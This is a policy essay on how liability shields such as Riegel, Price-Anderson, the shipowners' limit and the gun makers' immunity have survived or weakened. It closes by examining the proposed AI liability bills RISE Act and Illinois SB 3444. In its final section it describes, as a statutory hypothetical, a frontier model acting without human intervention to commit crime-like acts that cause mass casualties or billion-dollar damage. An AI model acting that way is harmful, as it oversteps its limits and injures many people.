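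The lawsuits angered the public. People called for a boycott of MGM's hotels, as Fortune (2018) reported, and a survivors' group accused the company of "re-victimizing" them, in a statement quoted in MPR News' *MGM files lawsuits denying liability over Las Vegas shooting* (2018). MGM replied that federal court would spare victims years of litigation. It drew more criticism, according to Fox Business' *APNewsBreak*, when it offered to give $500 to charity for each victim who agreed to forgo formal delivery of the lawsuit, which could cost up to $250 a person.

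MGM made little progress in court either. In October 2018 a panel of federal judges refused to combine the cases, noting that pending motions might end the federal litigation (The Nevada Independent, *Federal judicial panel rejects MGM Resorts' lawsuit centralization request*). A year later MGM agreed to settle for between $735 million and $800 million (Fortune, *MGM Resorts Reaches Las Vegas Shooting Settlement, Worth Up to $800 million*, 2019).

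A judge approved the full $800 million settlement in September 2020. Insurers paid $751 million and MGM paid $49 million without admitting liability (Ritter, 2020, *Judge approves $800 million Las Vegas shooting settlement*). More than 4,400 people shared the money, an average of about $180,000 each before legal fees, with a minimum of $5,000 for those who had not sought medical treatment.

The settlement ended the dispute before a court ruled on MGM's reading of the Act, and nobody yet knows how far the shield extends beyond the seller. The shield itself has survived, as Congress did not change the law and the Department of Homeland Security has continued to approve products. One approval in its *Approved Technologies*, for a radar-based weapons detector, runs until September 2030. MGM's experience suggests that a consumer business may find such a defence too unpopular to pursue to the end.

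### Medical devices and *Riegel v. Medtronic*

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies a much more demanding test to some medical devices. Congress gave it this role in 1976, after doctors linked the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive implant, to serious infections and several deaths. The same law forbids states to impose device safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones.

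In 1996 a Medtronic balloon catheter burst inside Charles Riegel's coronary artery, and he needed emergency bypass surgery. The label warned against using the catheter in arteries like Riegel's and against inflating it beyond eight atmospheres of pressure, but his surgeon had inflated it to ten. Riegel and his wife sued Medtronic over the catheter's design, labelling and manufacture.

In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for Medtronic, whose catheter had received premarket approval from the FDA. The Court reasoned that a jury verdict against an approved design would impose a state safety requirement on top of the federal one. For premarket approval, the FDA reviews a device's design, manufacture and label, spending an average of 1,200 hours on each application. After approval, the manufacturer needs the FDA's permission to make changes that affect safety.

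Most devices reach the market by a shorter route, in which the manufacturer shows only that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices this way and gave premarket approval to 32, about 1% of the total. Review by the shorter route took about 20 hours on average. The Court had held in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that this clearance does not block ordinary lawsuits, because the FDA compares the two devices and does not formally decide whether the new one is safe.

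Under the two rulings, manufacturers get more protection from lawsuits when their devices pass a stricter safety review. This could encourage them to choose the stricter review, but the 2005 figures give little sign that many do so for the immunity. Oddly, the rulings also mean that someone hurt by an approved heart valve may have fewer rights than someone hurt by a powered wheelchair.

The Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* sets out the arguments for and against the ruling. Supporters say FDA scientists can weigh a device's benefits against its risks better than a jury can. Opponents reply that the FDA depends on manufacturers for information, and that lawsuits have uncovered dangers it missed. They add that a manufacturer might learn of a problem after approval and be slow to act. Supporters answer that the market will push companies to improve their products, though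 patients cannot easily inspect a device.

The immunity has an exception for "parallel" claims, which allege that the manufacturer broke the FDA's rules. Courts disagree about how much detail such a claim needs. The exception does little for a patient whose device matched an approved but defective design.

A company that deceives the FDA does not clearly lose its protection either. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the Supreme Court held that patients could not sue on the ground that a company had lied to the agency to win clearance, and left that fraud for the FDA to punish. Under the SAFETY Act, by contrast, fraud on the department defeats the presumption.

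### Attempts to reverse the ruling

Opponents of *Riegel* thought they had an opportunity in March 2009, when the Supreme Court let a Vermont woman keep a $6.7 million award against the drugmaker Wyeth. She had lost an arm after an improper injection of an FDA-approved drug. The law on drugs has no pre-emption clause like the one for devices, so patients injured by approved drugs had better legal protection than those injured by approved devices. The next day, Democrats introduced a bill to end the difference, according to Insurance Journal (2009).

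The bill would have allowed state damages claims over devices, including claims already in court. Faegre Drinker (2009) noted that it could be read to end pre-emption for devices altogether. The bill did not pass, even though consumer groups supported it and Democrats controlled Congress and the presidency.

Medtronic stopped selling the Sprint Fidelis, a wire that connects a defibrillator to the heart, in 2007 because the wire could fracture. Patients sued, but in 2010 a federal appeals court relied on *Riegel* to uphold the dismissal of their suits. Medtronic still agreed to pay $268 million to settle claims over the wire.

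Essure, a permanent contraceptive implant with premarket approval, prompted another attempt to remove legal protection. Thousands of women reported injuries such as chronic pain and perforated organs. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *After medical device harm getting your day in court* supported a bill to remove the implant's protection and welcomed signs that a federal judge in Philadelphia was troubled by that protection. Congress did not pass the bill, but courts allowed some claims to proceed. In 2020 Essure's owner, Bayer, agreed to pay about $1.6 billion to settle most of the roughly 39,000 claims in the United States.

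In 2019 members of both parties tried again to reverse *Riegel* (Office of Rosa DeLauro, *DeLauro, Schakowsky, Fitzpatrick Reintroduce Medical Device Safety Act*, 2019), but the bill died in a House subcommittee. The rule has therefore lasted since 2008, although large groups of patients have sometimes won settlements despite it.

### Car safety standards

Congress made the opposite choice for cars. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 lets the federal government set minimum safety standards. Manufacturers certify that their own cars comply, and the regulator tests some of them and can order recalls. But under the Act's savings clause, a provision that preserves existing legal rights, complying with a federal standard "does not exempt a person from liability at common law".

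In 1972 the Ford Pinto complied with the federal standard on fuel leaks, which covered only frontal crashes. That year, another car hit a stalled Pinto from behind in California, and the Pinto's fuel tank leaked and caught fire. The driver died, and a 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, was severely burned. A jury still found Ford liable in 1978 and awarded Grimshaw $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge reduced to $3.5 million. By then the government had extended the standard to rear-end crashes. If compliance had barred the suit, the gap in the earlier standard would have left Grimshaw unable to recover damages from Ford.

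The Supreme Court has recognised a limited exception to the savings clause. In 1992 Alexis Geier hit a tree in a 1987 Honda Accord that had seat belts but no airbag, and she sued Honda for not installing one. The federal standard for that model year required only some of a manufacturer's new cars to have airbags or another automatic restraint. The Transportation Department had wanted manufacturers to use a mix of devices and introduce them gradually, partly because it feared a public backlash against airbags. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Court ruled 5–4 that a duty to install an airbag would conflict with this plan, so federal law barred Geier's claim.

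Manufacturers then argued that any federal standard offering a choice of equipment blocked suits over the option they chose. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), Thanh Williamson's family sued because the minivan seat where she died had only a lap belt. The standard allowed either a lap belt or a lap-and-shoulder belt in that seat. The Court unanimously allowed the suit. The government had permitted lap belts mainly because lap-and-shoulder belts did not seem worth their cost, and a verdict would not disrupt any wider plan.

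A carmaker can still use compliance as evidence that its design was reasonable, and some states give it more weight. Since 2003 Texas has presumed that a manufacturer is not liable if its product met the mandatory federal standard for the risk in question. An injured person can rebut the presumption by showing that the standard was inadequate or that the manufacturer withheld relevant information from the government. This puts the burden on the victim, but complying with an outdated standard is not a complete defence.

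### State laws on data breaches

Ohio created a stronger reward for compliance in 2018. If hackers steal personal data from a company, the company has a complete defence to Ohio tort claims over its security, provided it had followed a written security programme that "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework. One such framework comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. When the publisher revises a framework, companies have a year to conform to the new version.

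Crowell & Moring's *Reducing Your Exposure* (2026) lists nine states with some version of this protection. The conditions and rewards vary a great deal.

| State and starting year | What the company must do | What it gains |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada, 2010 | Follow the payment card industry's standard, or encrypt data if it takes no cards | No liability for damages, except for gross negligence or intentional misconduct |
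| Ohio, 2018 | Follow a recognised framework | A defence to tort claims |
| Utah, 2021 | Follow a recognised framework or a reasonable programme of its own | A defence to a wider range of state claims |
| Connecticut, 2021 | Follow a recognised framework | No punitive damages, with exceptions |
| Iowa, 2023 | Follow a recognised framework and meet a spending test | A defence to tort claims |
| Tennessee, 2024 | Avoid gross negligence and wilful misconduct | No liability in class actions |
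| Texas, 2025 | Have fewer than 250 employees and follow a recognised framework | No punitive damages |

Iowa's spending test is hard to justify. Quinn Emanuel's *New State-Level Safe Harbor Statutes Attempt to Curb Data Breach Litigation Risks* (2025) explains that a company expecting a probable loss of up to $5 million must spend at least $5 million on security. A sensible company would usually spend less, because the breach may never happen and no programme eliminates the risk. Tennessee's law has the opposite problem. It requires no security programme at all, which makes it an immunity with an exception rather than a true safe harbor. Nebraska copied that approach in 2025.

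Proving compliance may also be difficult. No public body checks a company's programme in advance, and the NIST framework has no standard certificate, as ZwillGen's *Ohio Provides Breach Litigation Safe Harbor to Businesses* (2018) points out. A company must persuade a court after the breach, probably with expert witnesses on both sides, so it may have to go through the expensive part of a lawsuit before it can use the defence. A breach that affects customers in many states also exposes it to claims that Ohio's law does not cover.

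There is little evidence that the laws have changed the outcome of cases. Surveys by Quinn Emanuel and Crowell & Moring, law firms advising companies that might use the defences, cite no case that a company won by using one. Some companies may have used the defences to settle for less, which would leave no public record. Data breach class actions rose nationwide from 476 in 2021 to 2,040 in 2023, according to JD Supra, but only a few states had the laws and breaches were also increasing, so the rise does not prove that the laws failed.

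In 2024 the governors of Florida and West Virginia vetoed similar bills (Locke Lord, *Cybersecurity Safe Harbors*, 2024). Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, objected that the bill would encourage companies to do the minimum.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A certificate is worth less when the company seeking it does much of the checking. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every new type of airliner, but it has long let manufacturers' employees do part of the work on its behalf. For the 737 MAX, it delegated most of the work to a unit inside Boeing. Boeing paid the unit's employees, who were supposed to represent the FAA.

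The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push its nose down without any action by the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor. In October 2018 a faulty reading triggered it on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the plane crashed into the sea. In March 2019 the same thing happened in Ethiopia. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Boeing admitted in a 2021 agreement with prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. But delegation and deception do not fully explain the failure, because a public checker can also be too slow or too trusting. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem, yet it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a solution.

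Regulators in China, Europe and elsewhere grounded the aircraft before the FAA did. European regulators would normally have relied on the FAA's review for much of the work, but they then reviewed the redesigned software themselves.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who do delegated work, and managers who interfere with them face penalties. Manufacturers must disclose information about systems that can move the aircraft without a pilot's command. Before the FAA delegates related work, it must also review critical assumptions about how pilots will react.

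Congress let the FAA keep delegating certification work to manufacturers because the agency lacked the staff to do it all itself. In 2019, the FAA took away Boeing's authority to issue final airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAX planes, and it began returning part of that authority in September 2025.

The certificate did not give Boeing immunity. An appeals court had held in *Sikkelee v. Precision Airmotive* (2016) that FAA approval of a design does not generally block state claims that the design is defective. In 2021 Boeing accepted liability for compensatory damages in the Ethiopian crash, so juries had to decide only how much some families should receive. Under a rule like *Riegel*, the families would have had to identify a breach of the FAA's own requirements to sue over the design.

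### Matching the protection to the check

The table compares the main arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who checks | How the standard changes | What compliance is worth in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFETY Act certification | A government department, using the seller's analyses | Review when approval expires | A cap and a presumption against liability |
| Device with premarket approval | The FDA, using the manufacturer's data | FDA approval of design changes; power to withdraw approval | Immunity from most claims |
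| Cars | The manufacturer, with government tests of some models | New federal rules | Usually only evidence |
| Ohio's data law | A court, after the breach | One year to adopt a revised framework | A complete defence to tort claims |
| Airliners | The FAA and the manufacturer's own staff | New federal rules, with exceptions for older designs | Usually only evidence |

Safety standards fall behind the risks they cover, and the form of protection then determines who bears the loss. If compliance is only evidence in a company's favor, the company can still lose a suit over a danger the regulator has not yet addressed, as Ford did. The victim bears the loss if compliance brings immunity. Updating the standard automatically, as Ohio does, reduces the delay but depends on whoever publishes the framework to revise it. Political pressure can also preserve an old standard. The 2020 law required airliners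 certified after a two-year grace period to have modern crew-alerting systems, but in December 2022 Congress exempted two new versions of the 737 MAX, subject to other safety changes.

Checking compliance earlier gives companies more certainty but makes the check less accurate. A device maker knows on the day of approval that it has protection, but the FDA decides before it can see how the device performs over years of use. A court judges an Ohio company's compliance on the facts at the time of the breach, which is fairer to victims but leaves the company much less certain of protection when it decides how much to spend. A presumption like the one in Texas is a reasonable compromise because it gives the company an advantage it can plan around and still lets victims show that the standard was inadequate.

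Relying on private auditors creates another difficulty, which also matters for recent AI bills that include them. The payment card standard that Nevada adopted relies partly on assessors whom companies hire and pay. The retailer Target obtained certification under the standard in September 2013, and within about three months hackers had stolen the details of 40 million payment cards from it. An assessor that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient, and even an honest one checks a company's systems only at one point in time.

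Card companies have generally responded to such breaches by questioning the breached company's compliance rather than the standard. In 2009 a Visa executive said that no company had been found compliant at the time of its breach. If courts reasoned the same way, a safe harbor that requires actual compliance would protect almost no company that needed it. But if a certificate alone were enough, Target's customers would have lost their claims because an assessor had approved the company's systems a few weeks before the breach.

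## Whether design explains survival: a comparison, tested on four more shields

The four main shields differ in almost every part of their design, and they have fared differently.

| | Airline treaties | Price-Anderson Act | Vaccine programme (VICP) | Section 230 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it bars | Until 2003, damages above a fixed sum per passenger | Damages above about $16.3 billion per accident | Most suits against manufacturers | Most suits over what users post |
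| Other payment for victims | None | An industry pool, up to the ceiling | A fund from a tax on each dose | None |
| Conduct that forfeits protection | Wilful misconduct | None | Faulty manufacture; fraud or other unlawful acts over warnings | Helping to create the content; knowingly taking part in trafficking |
| Indexing for inflation | Not until 2003 | Since 1988, except for small reactors | None | No sums to index |
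| Who can change it | Governments, by treaty | Congress, with expiry dates | Congress; the health secretary can change the list of injuries | Congress; courts, by interpretation |
| Outcome | Amended, bypassed, waived, then replaced | Amended and renewed | Kept largely intact | Amended once, increasingly bypassed by courts |

Five features might explain why some shields last. Paying victims from another source leaves fewer people with a reason to attack the shield. A liability limit that rises with prices avoids the gradual loss of value that discredited the Warsaw limits. Required periodic reviews give reformers a regular chance to fix the terms. An exception for gross misconduct lets victims recover damages in the most outrageous cases without a change in the law. An organised industry that might leave can persuade a legislature that repeal would deprive the public of something it needs.

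A rival explanation is that design matters little and some shields have survived because no loss has been large enough to test them. Price-Anderson, whose ceiling has never been tested, could be an example.

Comparing the four main shields is not enough to separate these explanations, because both shields that pay victims also protect industries whose suppliers left or threatened to leave, and only Price-Anderson has a review date. Four other shields combine these features differently.

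### The shipowners' limit of 1851

The Limitation of Liability Act of 1851 lets a shipowner limit its liability to the value of the ship plus its earnings from the voyage. Courts value the ship after the accident, so more damage to the ship means a lower limit. After the tanker Torrey Canyon spilled nearly 120,000 tons of crude oil into the English Channel in 1967, its owner claimed a limit of $50, the value of the one lifeboat that salvagers recovered (Stevenson 2025, *The Limitation of Liability Act and DIVE BOAT Act's Impacts*).

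Congress wanted to attract investors to American shipping, which was struggling to compete with Britain's. But to get the protection, the owner must prove that it had no "privity or knowledge" of the fault that caused the accident, which roughly means that it played no part in the fault and could not have discovered it with reasonable care. The Congressional Research Service's *The Baltimore Bridge Collapse and the Limitation of Liability Act of 1851* (2024) explains that courts usually let an owner keep the limit when a competent crew makes a navigation mistake. The owner of a cargo ship that destroyed part of Tampa Bay's Sunshine Skyway Bridge, killing 35 people, lost the limit because its crew was incompetent. According to figures Stevenson cites, courts granted the limit in 42 of 122 cases from 1961 to 1996, or about a third.

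About 1,500 people died when the Titanic sank in 1912. Its British owner asked an American court to apply the Act, and the Supreme Court ruled that a foreign company could use it. Little remained of the ship except lifeboats, so the limit would have been less than $100,000, against claims of more than $16 million. Families could argue that the company shared the fault, because its chairman had been on board. The company settled for $664,000, according to the US International Trade Commission. That was several times the limit but only about 4% of the claims.

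Congress tightened the rules on ships' radios after the Titanic but did not change the liability limit. It also left the limit alone after the Eastland capsized in the Chicago River in 1915, killing at least 835 people, although its owners also sought to use the limit, according to Mondaq. Congress first softened the limit for deaths and injuries in 1935, after a fire on the cruise liner Morro Castle. The fire killed 137 people according to gCaptain's *Amendments to the Limitation of Liability Act Through the Years*, or about 123 according to Mondaq.

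The 1935 amendment created a minimum fund, based on the ship's tonnage, for deaths and injuries on some types of ship. The minimum has been $420 per ton since 1984. If it had kept up with prices, it would now be about $1,300 per ton.

The next major change followed another fire, which killed 34 people in September 2019 on the Conception, a dive boat anchored off California. Federal investigators blamed the operator for not making sure the crew patrolled at night. Within days the owners asked a court to limit their liability to the value of the boat, which was zero because the fire had destroyed it. The National Law Review describes a public outcry like the one in 1935. In December 2022 Congress removed the limit for small passenger vessels but kept it for larger ships. Claims Journal links the change directly to the fire.

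Some dive-boat operators say their insurance now costs two to five times as much, and one in Florida reported an increase of $160,000. Their trade association has lobbied Congress to restore the limit for boats that make only day trips.

A much larger loss tested the general limit in March 2024, when the container ship Dali lost power and brought down Baltimore's Key Bridge, killing six construction workers. The ship's owner and operator asked a court to limit their liability to about $43.7 million. In May 2026, less than three weeks before the trial, they finalised a settlement that pays Maryland $2.25 billion, more than 50 times that sum. The state said it had taken the companies' resources and insurance limits into account (Maryland Office of the Attorney General, *Attorney General Brown Announces Final Settlement with Owners and Operators*, 2026). The companies also paid the US government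 $102 million and settled with the workers' families for undisclosed sums (Simpson, *Ship Owner Seeks Dismissal of Economic Loss Claims From Baltimore Bridge Collapse*, 2026).

Many smaller claimants got nothing because of a 1927 Supreme Court decision that generally bars people from recovering economic losses unless the accident damaged their own property. Simpson (2026), in *Judge Throws Out Bulk of Economic Claims Over Baltimore Bridge Tragedy*, reports that a federal judge relied on that decision in August to dismiss most of the remaining claims for lost business and tax revenue. Repealing the 1851 Act's limit on shipowners' liability would not have helped these claimants.

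The Act has lasted 175 years with no compensation fund, no indexing and no review date, so a shield can survive without any of them. It also survived the Titanic and Eastland disasters, so a lack of severe tests does not explain its survival well. The disasters that did lead to changes in the Act, the Morro Castle and the Conception, killed far fewer people.

The industry's influence fits the history better. Defenders of the limit warn that repeal would put American shipowners at a disadvantage, because most shipping nations have a similar law. International shipping companies can take their business elsewhere, but dive-boat operators in California or Florida, who lost their protection, cannot easily do so.

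### The oil spill cap

In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska, and the following year Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act. The Act made companies strictly liable for oil spills but capped their liability. A company responsible for an offshore well must pay the whole cost of the cleanup, but the original law capped its liability for other damage at $75 million. A trust fund, financed mainly by a tax on each barrel of oil, could cover costs above the cap, up to $1 billion per spill.

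A company loses the cap if its gross negligence, wilful misconduct or breach of a federal safety rule caused the spill. It also loses the cap if it fails to report the spill or cooperate with the response.

The Act required the president to adjust the limits for inflation at least every three years, but the limit for offshore wells did not change for more than two decades. By 2011 it should have been about $125 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Liability and Compensation Issues Raised by the 2010 Gulf Oil Spill*.

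On April 20, 2010, explosions on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers. Over about 84 days, BP's well released more than 200 million gallons of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. BP estimated the total cost at $41 billion. It said it would pay all "legitimate claims", and in June it agreed with the White House to put $20 billion into a claims fund. In a court filing that October, BP (2010) formally waived the cap, denied gross negligence and urged the other companies responsible for the well to waive their limits too. By February 2011 the fund had paid $3.4 billion, 45 times the cap.

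The cap might not have protected BP anyway. In September 2014 a federal judge found the company grossly negligent, which exposed it to fines of up to $18 billion (Fisk and Calkins 2014, *BP Seeks Review of 'Gross Negligence' Ruling*). BP could have fought over the cap for years, as Korean Air Lines did over its treaty limit after Flight 007, but it had a large American business to protect and enough money to pay.

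In July 2010 the House voted to remove the cap for offshore wells, but the Senate never voted on a similar bill. BP's promise to pay probably made the matter less urgent, because the people who would have complained most about the cap were receiving money. In December 2014 the offshore energy regulator, BOEM (2014), announced it would raise the cap to about $134 million, which was the most it could set without a new law and about 0.3% of BP's cost estimate.

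Deepwater Horizon supports the idea that a misconduct exception helps a shield survive. The exception gave BP a reason to waive the cap, and the waiver let Congress leave the law unchanged. But the outcome depended on BP's wealth. A small drilling company might have gone bankrupt, leaving victims with the trust fund's $1 billion.

Industry pressure also played a part. Opponents of a higher cap argued that insurers could not cover $10 billion and that smaller companies would have to stop drilling offshore. The insurance argument looked weaker by September 2010, when the insurer Munich Re advertised cover of $10 billion to $20 billion.

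The indexing rule cannot explain the cap's survival, because nobody had applied it to offshore wells when the disaster happened.

### The gun makers' immunity

The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 bars most lawsuits against gun makers and dealers over crimes that others commit with their guns. Congress passed it after dozens of cities had sued the industry. The Act provides no fund for victims and has no expiry date.

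It has exceptions, including one for some defective products. Another allows a suit if a company "knowingly violated" a state or federal law on the sale or marketing of guns and the violation caused the harm (Faegre Drinker, *Supreme Court Decides Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*, 2025).

In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. He used a Bushmaster rifle, a brand owned by Remington. The Senate voted down new gun controls four months later, and Congress did not change the immunity.

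In 2014 the families of nine of the victims sued, arguing that Remington had broken Connecticut's unfair trade practices law by marketing a military-style rifle to civilians for violent use. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court let this claim proceed by a 4–3 vote, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear Remington's appeal. Remington filed for bankruptcy in 2020. In February 2022 its insurers agreed to pay the nine families $73 million. No court decided whether the marketing had influenced the gunman. The families of the other 17 victims had not joined the suit and did not share in the settlement.

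Mexico invoked the same exception on a different theory when it sued seven American gun manufacturers and a distributor, accusing them of helping dealers who illegally sold guns to traffickers. On June 5, 2025, the Supreme Court ruled 9–0 that the immunity barred the suit. According to SCOTUSblog's *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*, the Court held that Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the manufacturers aided and abetted the dealers' unlawful sales. TLB's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit but Denies Blanket Immunity* argues that the ruling was limited. A suit with better evidence of a knowing violation could still succeed.

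The exception also gives state legislatures some control over a federal shield. Because it covers violations of state law, a state can create new duties for gun companies and so open new grounds for lawsuits. New York did this in 2021, and several other states have followed.

The gun makers' immunity counts strongly against two of the explanations, because it has survived without compensating victims and despite repeated mass shootings that attracted enormous attention. It supports the idea that an organised industry matters, but the threat to leave the market seems less important here than in vaccines or nuclear power. Gun makers have allies among gun owners, who vote, while few voters feel strongly about nuclear suppliers.

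### The airlines after September 11

On September 22, 2001, eleven days after the attacks, the president signed a law limiting the airlines' liability to the amount of their insurance. All four hijacked planes were on domestic flights, so the treaty limits did not apply to most passengers. Without the law, families could have sued for their full losses. That November, Congress extended similar protection to aircraft manufacturers, airport owners and others.

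The airlines had warned that they could not raise money or buy insurance while they faced claims for the destruction of the World Trade Center. Congress also gave them $5 billion in cash and offered up to $10 billion in loan guarantees.

The same law created a compensation fund for the injured and the families of the dead. Applicants did not have to prove fault, but they gave up the right to sue the airlines. Kenneth Feinberg, the lawyer who later ran BP's claims fund, based awards on factors such as the victim's age, income and dependants, and subtracted life insurance and similar payments. Taxpayers paid for the fund, and Congress set no limit on its total cost.

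About 97% of eligible families of the dead applied. The fund paid about $7 billion, with an average of about $2 million for each death. Fewer than 100 families chose to sue, and the last of those cases settled in 2011.

The fund worked less smoothly for illnesses that appeared later. Many rescue workers and local residents fell ill after the deadline for claims. Congress reopened the fund in 2011 but gave it a fixed budget, which began to run out. In February 2019 the fund's administrator announced that awards would fall by 50% to 70%. That July Congress promised enough money to keep the fund open until 2090.

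Of the four test cases, the fund is the best evidence that paying victims protects a shield. Nearly all the families took the payment and gave up the right to sue the airlines. When later victims found the terms inadequate, they campaigned for a better fund, not for the right to sue. The payments were generous, unlike those of the emergency vaccine programme. But the limit on the airlines' liability covers only the attacks of one day, so no later disaster can test it.

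The law also shows that a disaster can create a shield, as does the SAFETY Act of the following year.

None of the four test cases had a review date for the liability protection itself, so they cannot show whether one helps. Two instead set end dates for parts of their victim compensation schemes. The oil tax that supports the spill fund expired at the end of 1994 and did not resume until 2006, while the companies' liability caps stayed in force throughout. The September 11 fund closed to new claims in 2003, but the limit on the airlines' liability had no expiry date.

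### Research on how disasters change policy

Political scientists have studied when disasters change policy. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon argued that a crisis can open a brief window for change, and that change is more likely if someone has a proposal ready.

*After Disaster* (Thomas Birkland, 1997) examines this idea. It defines a "focusing event" as a sudden, uncommon and harmful event that the public and policymakers learn about at the same time. Birkland called such an event a "potential" focusing event until evidence showed what effect it had. Without this distinction, a researcher could count only the disasters that changed policy and conclude that disasters always change it.

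Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, using news coverage and testimony at congressional hearings. Large events usually drew more attention to a problem, but the response depended on who was organised to use that attention. After earthquakes, scientists and engineers came to Congress with proposals for reducing future damage. There was no comparable group for hurricanes, and the hearings were mostly about relief. The Exxon Valdez spill helped end a long deadlock in Congress over oil spill liability. After nuclear accidents, a well-organised industry faced well-organised opponents. Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* (2006) found that policymakers could learn from disasters, but that such learning was far from automatic.

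Hearings are a sign of attention, which is much easier to get than a new law. After Deepwater Horizon, the House voted to repeal both the core of the shipowners' limit and the cap for offshore wells, but the Senate voted on neither.

*The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2020) compared legislation over 25 years in states with and without a recent mass shooting. A mass shooting increased the number of gun bills introduced in a state by about 15% in the following year. Where Republicans controlled the legislature, it also increased the number of new laws loosening gun restrictions by about 75%. The study found no significant effect on new laws where Democrats were in control. This suggests that the party in power largely decides which way a disaster moves the law, and that some legislators respond by giving an industry more freedom.

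Much of this research concerns sudden events, so it may not apply well to harm that builds up slowly. DeLeo, Taylor, Crow and Birkland argued in 2021 that long crises such as the COVID-19 pandemic need a different model, because attention and policy keep changing while the harm continues. Vaccine injuries and harm from social media pose the same problem for this research.

### How much eight cases can show

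Across all eight shields, paying victims from another source looks like the most promising design feature for explaining survival. Price-Anderson, the vaccine programme, the oil spill cap and the September 11 law provide such a source, while the Warsaw limit, Section 230, the shipowners' limit and the gun makers' immunity do not. No legislature has repealed any of the eight outright, and only the Warsaw limit has been replaced by a new law or treaty.

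How strong the pattern looks depends on what counts as weakening a shield. The last column of the table gives the chance of a split at least this uneven if shields were weakened at random, regardless of payment.

| What counts as weakening | Weakened without other payment | Weakened with other payment | Chance of such a split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only replacement of the shield | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 in 2 |
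| Also exclusions by legislators and claims let through by courts | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 in 70 |
| Also BP's waiver | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 1 in 14 |
| Also the higher ceiling under Price-Anderson | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | About 1 in 5 |

Each of these definitions is defensible. After BP waived the cap, the cap remained law but did not limit what BP paid. The 1988 increase in Price-Anderson's ceiling exposed reactor owners to larger bills but probably also made the Act easier to defend.

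Even the most impressive figure in the table is weak evidence. The eight shields are well-known cases, nearly all American, and not a random sample. Shields that lapsed quietly or that a legislature refused to grant are much less likely to appear in a comparison like this. The cases are also not independent, since Deepwater Horizon tested both the oil spill cap and the shipowners' limit.

The shields that pay victims also tend to protect strong industries. Vaccine makers, reactor suppliers and airlines could all argue that the country would lose something essential if they were not protected. Their bargaining power may explain both why Congress paid victims and why the shields lasted. The shipowners' limit shows that a powerful industry can keep a shield for a very long time without paying victims. The clearest test of whether payment protects a shield would be a case with generous payment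 and an industry too weak to defend itself, but none of the eight cases has both.

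## The AI safe harbors proposed and enacted

In 2025 and 2026, American legislators proposed several liability shields for AI developers. The strongest, a federal bill and an Illinois bill that would have barred lawsuits, did not pass. California's bill originally offered something close to immunity, but legislators reduced it to a rule about evidence before it became law. None of these bills would have created a fund for victims.

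### The RISE Act: immunity for errors in professional work

In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), or RISE Act. It covers AI products that doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals use when serving clients. The bill would make a developer immune from civil liability for such a product's errors if the developer published two documents and told professionals about the product's known limits.

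One document is a model card, which describes the training data, test results, intended uses and risks. The other is the model specification, the instructions that shape the product's behaviour. These include the hidden prompt that the product receives before a user types anything, and the guidance for people who rate its answers during training. The developer could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing.

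Suppose a radiologist uses an AI tool that misses a tumour. Under the bill, the patient could sue the radiologist for malpractice but not the developer. If the radiologist had relied on the tool reasonably, the patient would probably recover nothing. The bill defines an "error" to include output that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm, so the immunity covers carelessness. A developer would lose the immunity only for recklessness or wilful misconduct, and the bill would still allow claims of fraud or knowing misrepresentation.

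Nobody would check the documents in advance. A developer that discovered a serious new fault would have 30 days to update them, and if it missed the deadline, it would lose immunity only if the delay caused the harm. If it found the fault on March 1, a patient injured on March 15 would generally have no claim against it. The developer would also have to disclose the fault but not fix it, although leaving a dangerous fault in place might be reckless.

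The bill's findings note that professionals already have a duty to understand their tools and need better information to meet it. This is a good argument in the case of a lawyer, who can check whether a case cited by a chatbot exists. It is weaker for the radiologist, because knowing how often a tool misses tumours doesn't reveal which scans it has misread. Congress has not passed the bill, which was to take effect on December 1, 2025.

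### Illinois SB 3444: no liability for the largest harms

Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham introduced a very different shield in February 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, would protect developers of frontier models, defined by training compute or cost, from liability for "critical harms". These are harms that a model causes or materially enables and that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come about through either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

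Under SB 3444's $1 billion threshold, a careless developer whose model did $900 million of damage by acting on its own could have owed the full amount, but it would have owed nothing if the damage had reached $1 billion. A nuclear-style cap stops liability from rising further, whereas reaching SB 3444's threshold would have removed it altogether.

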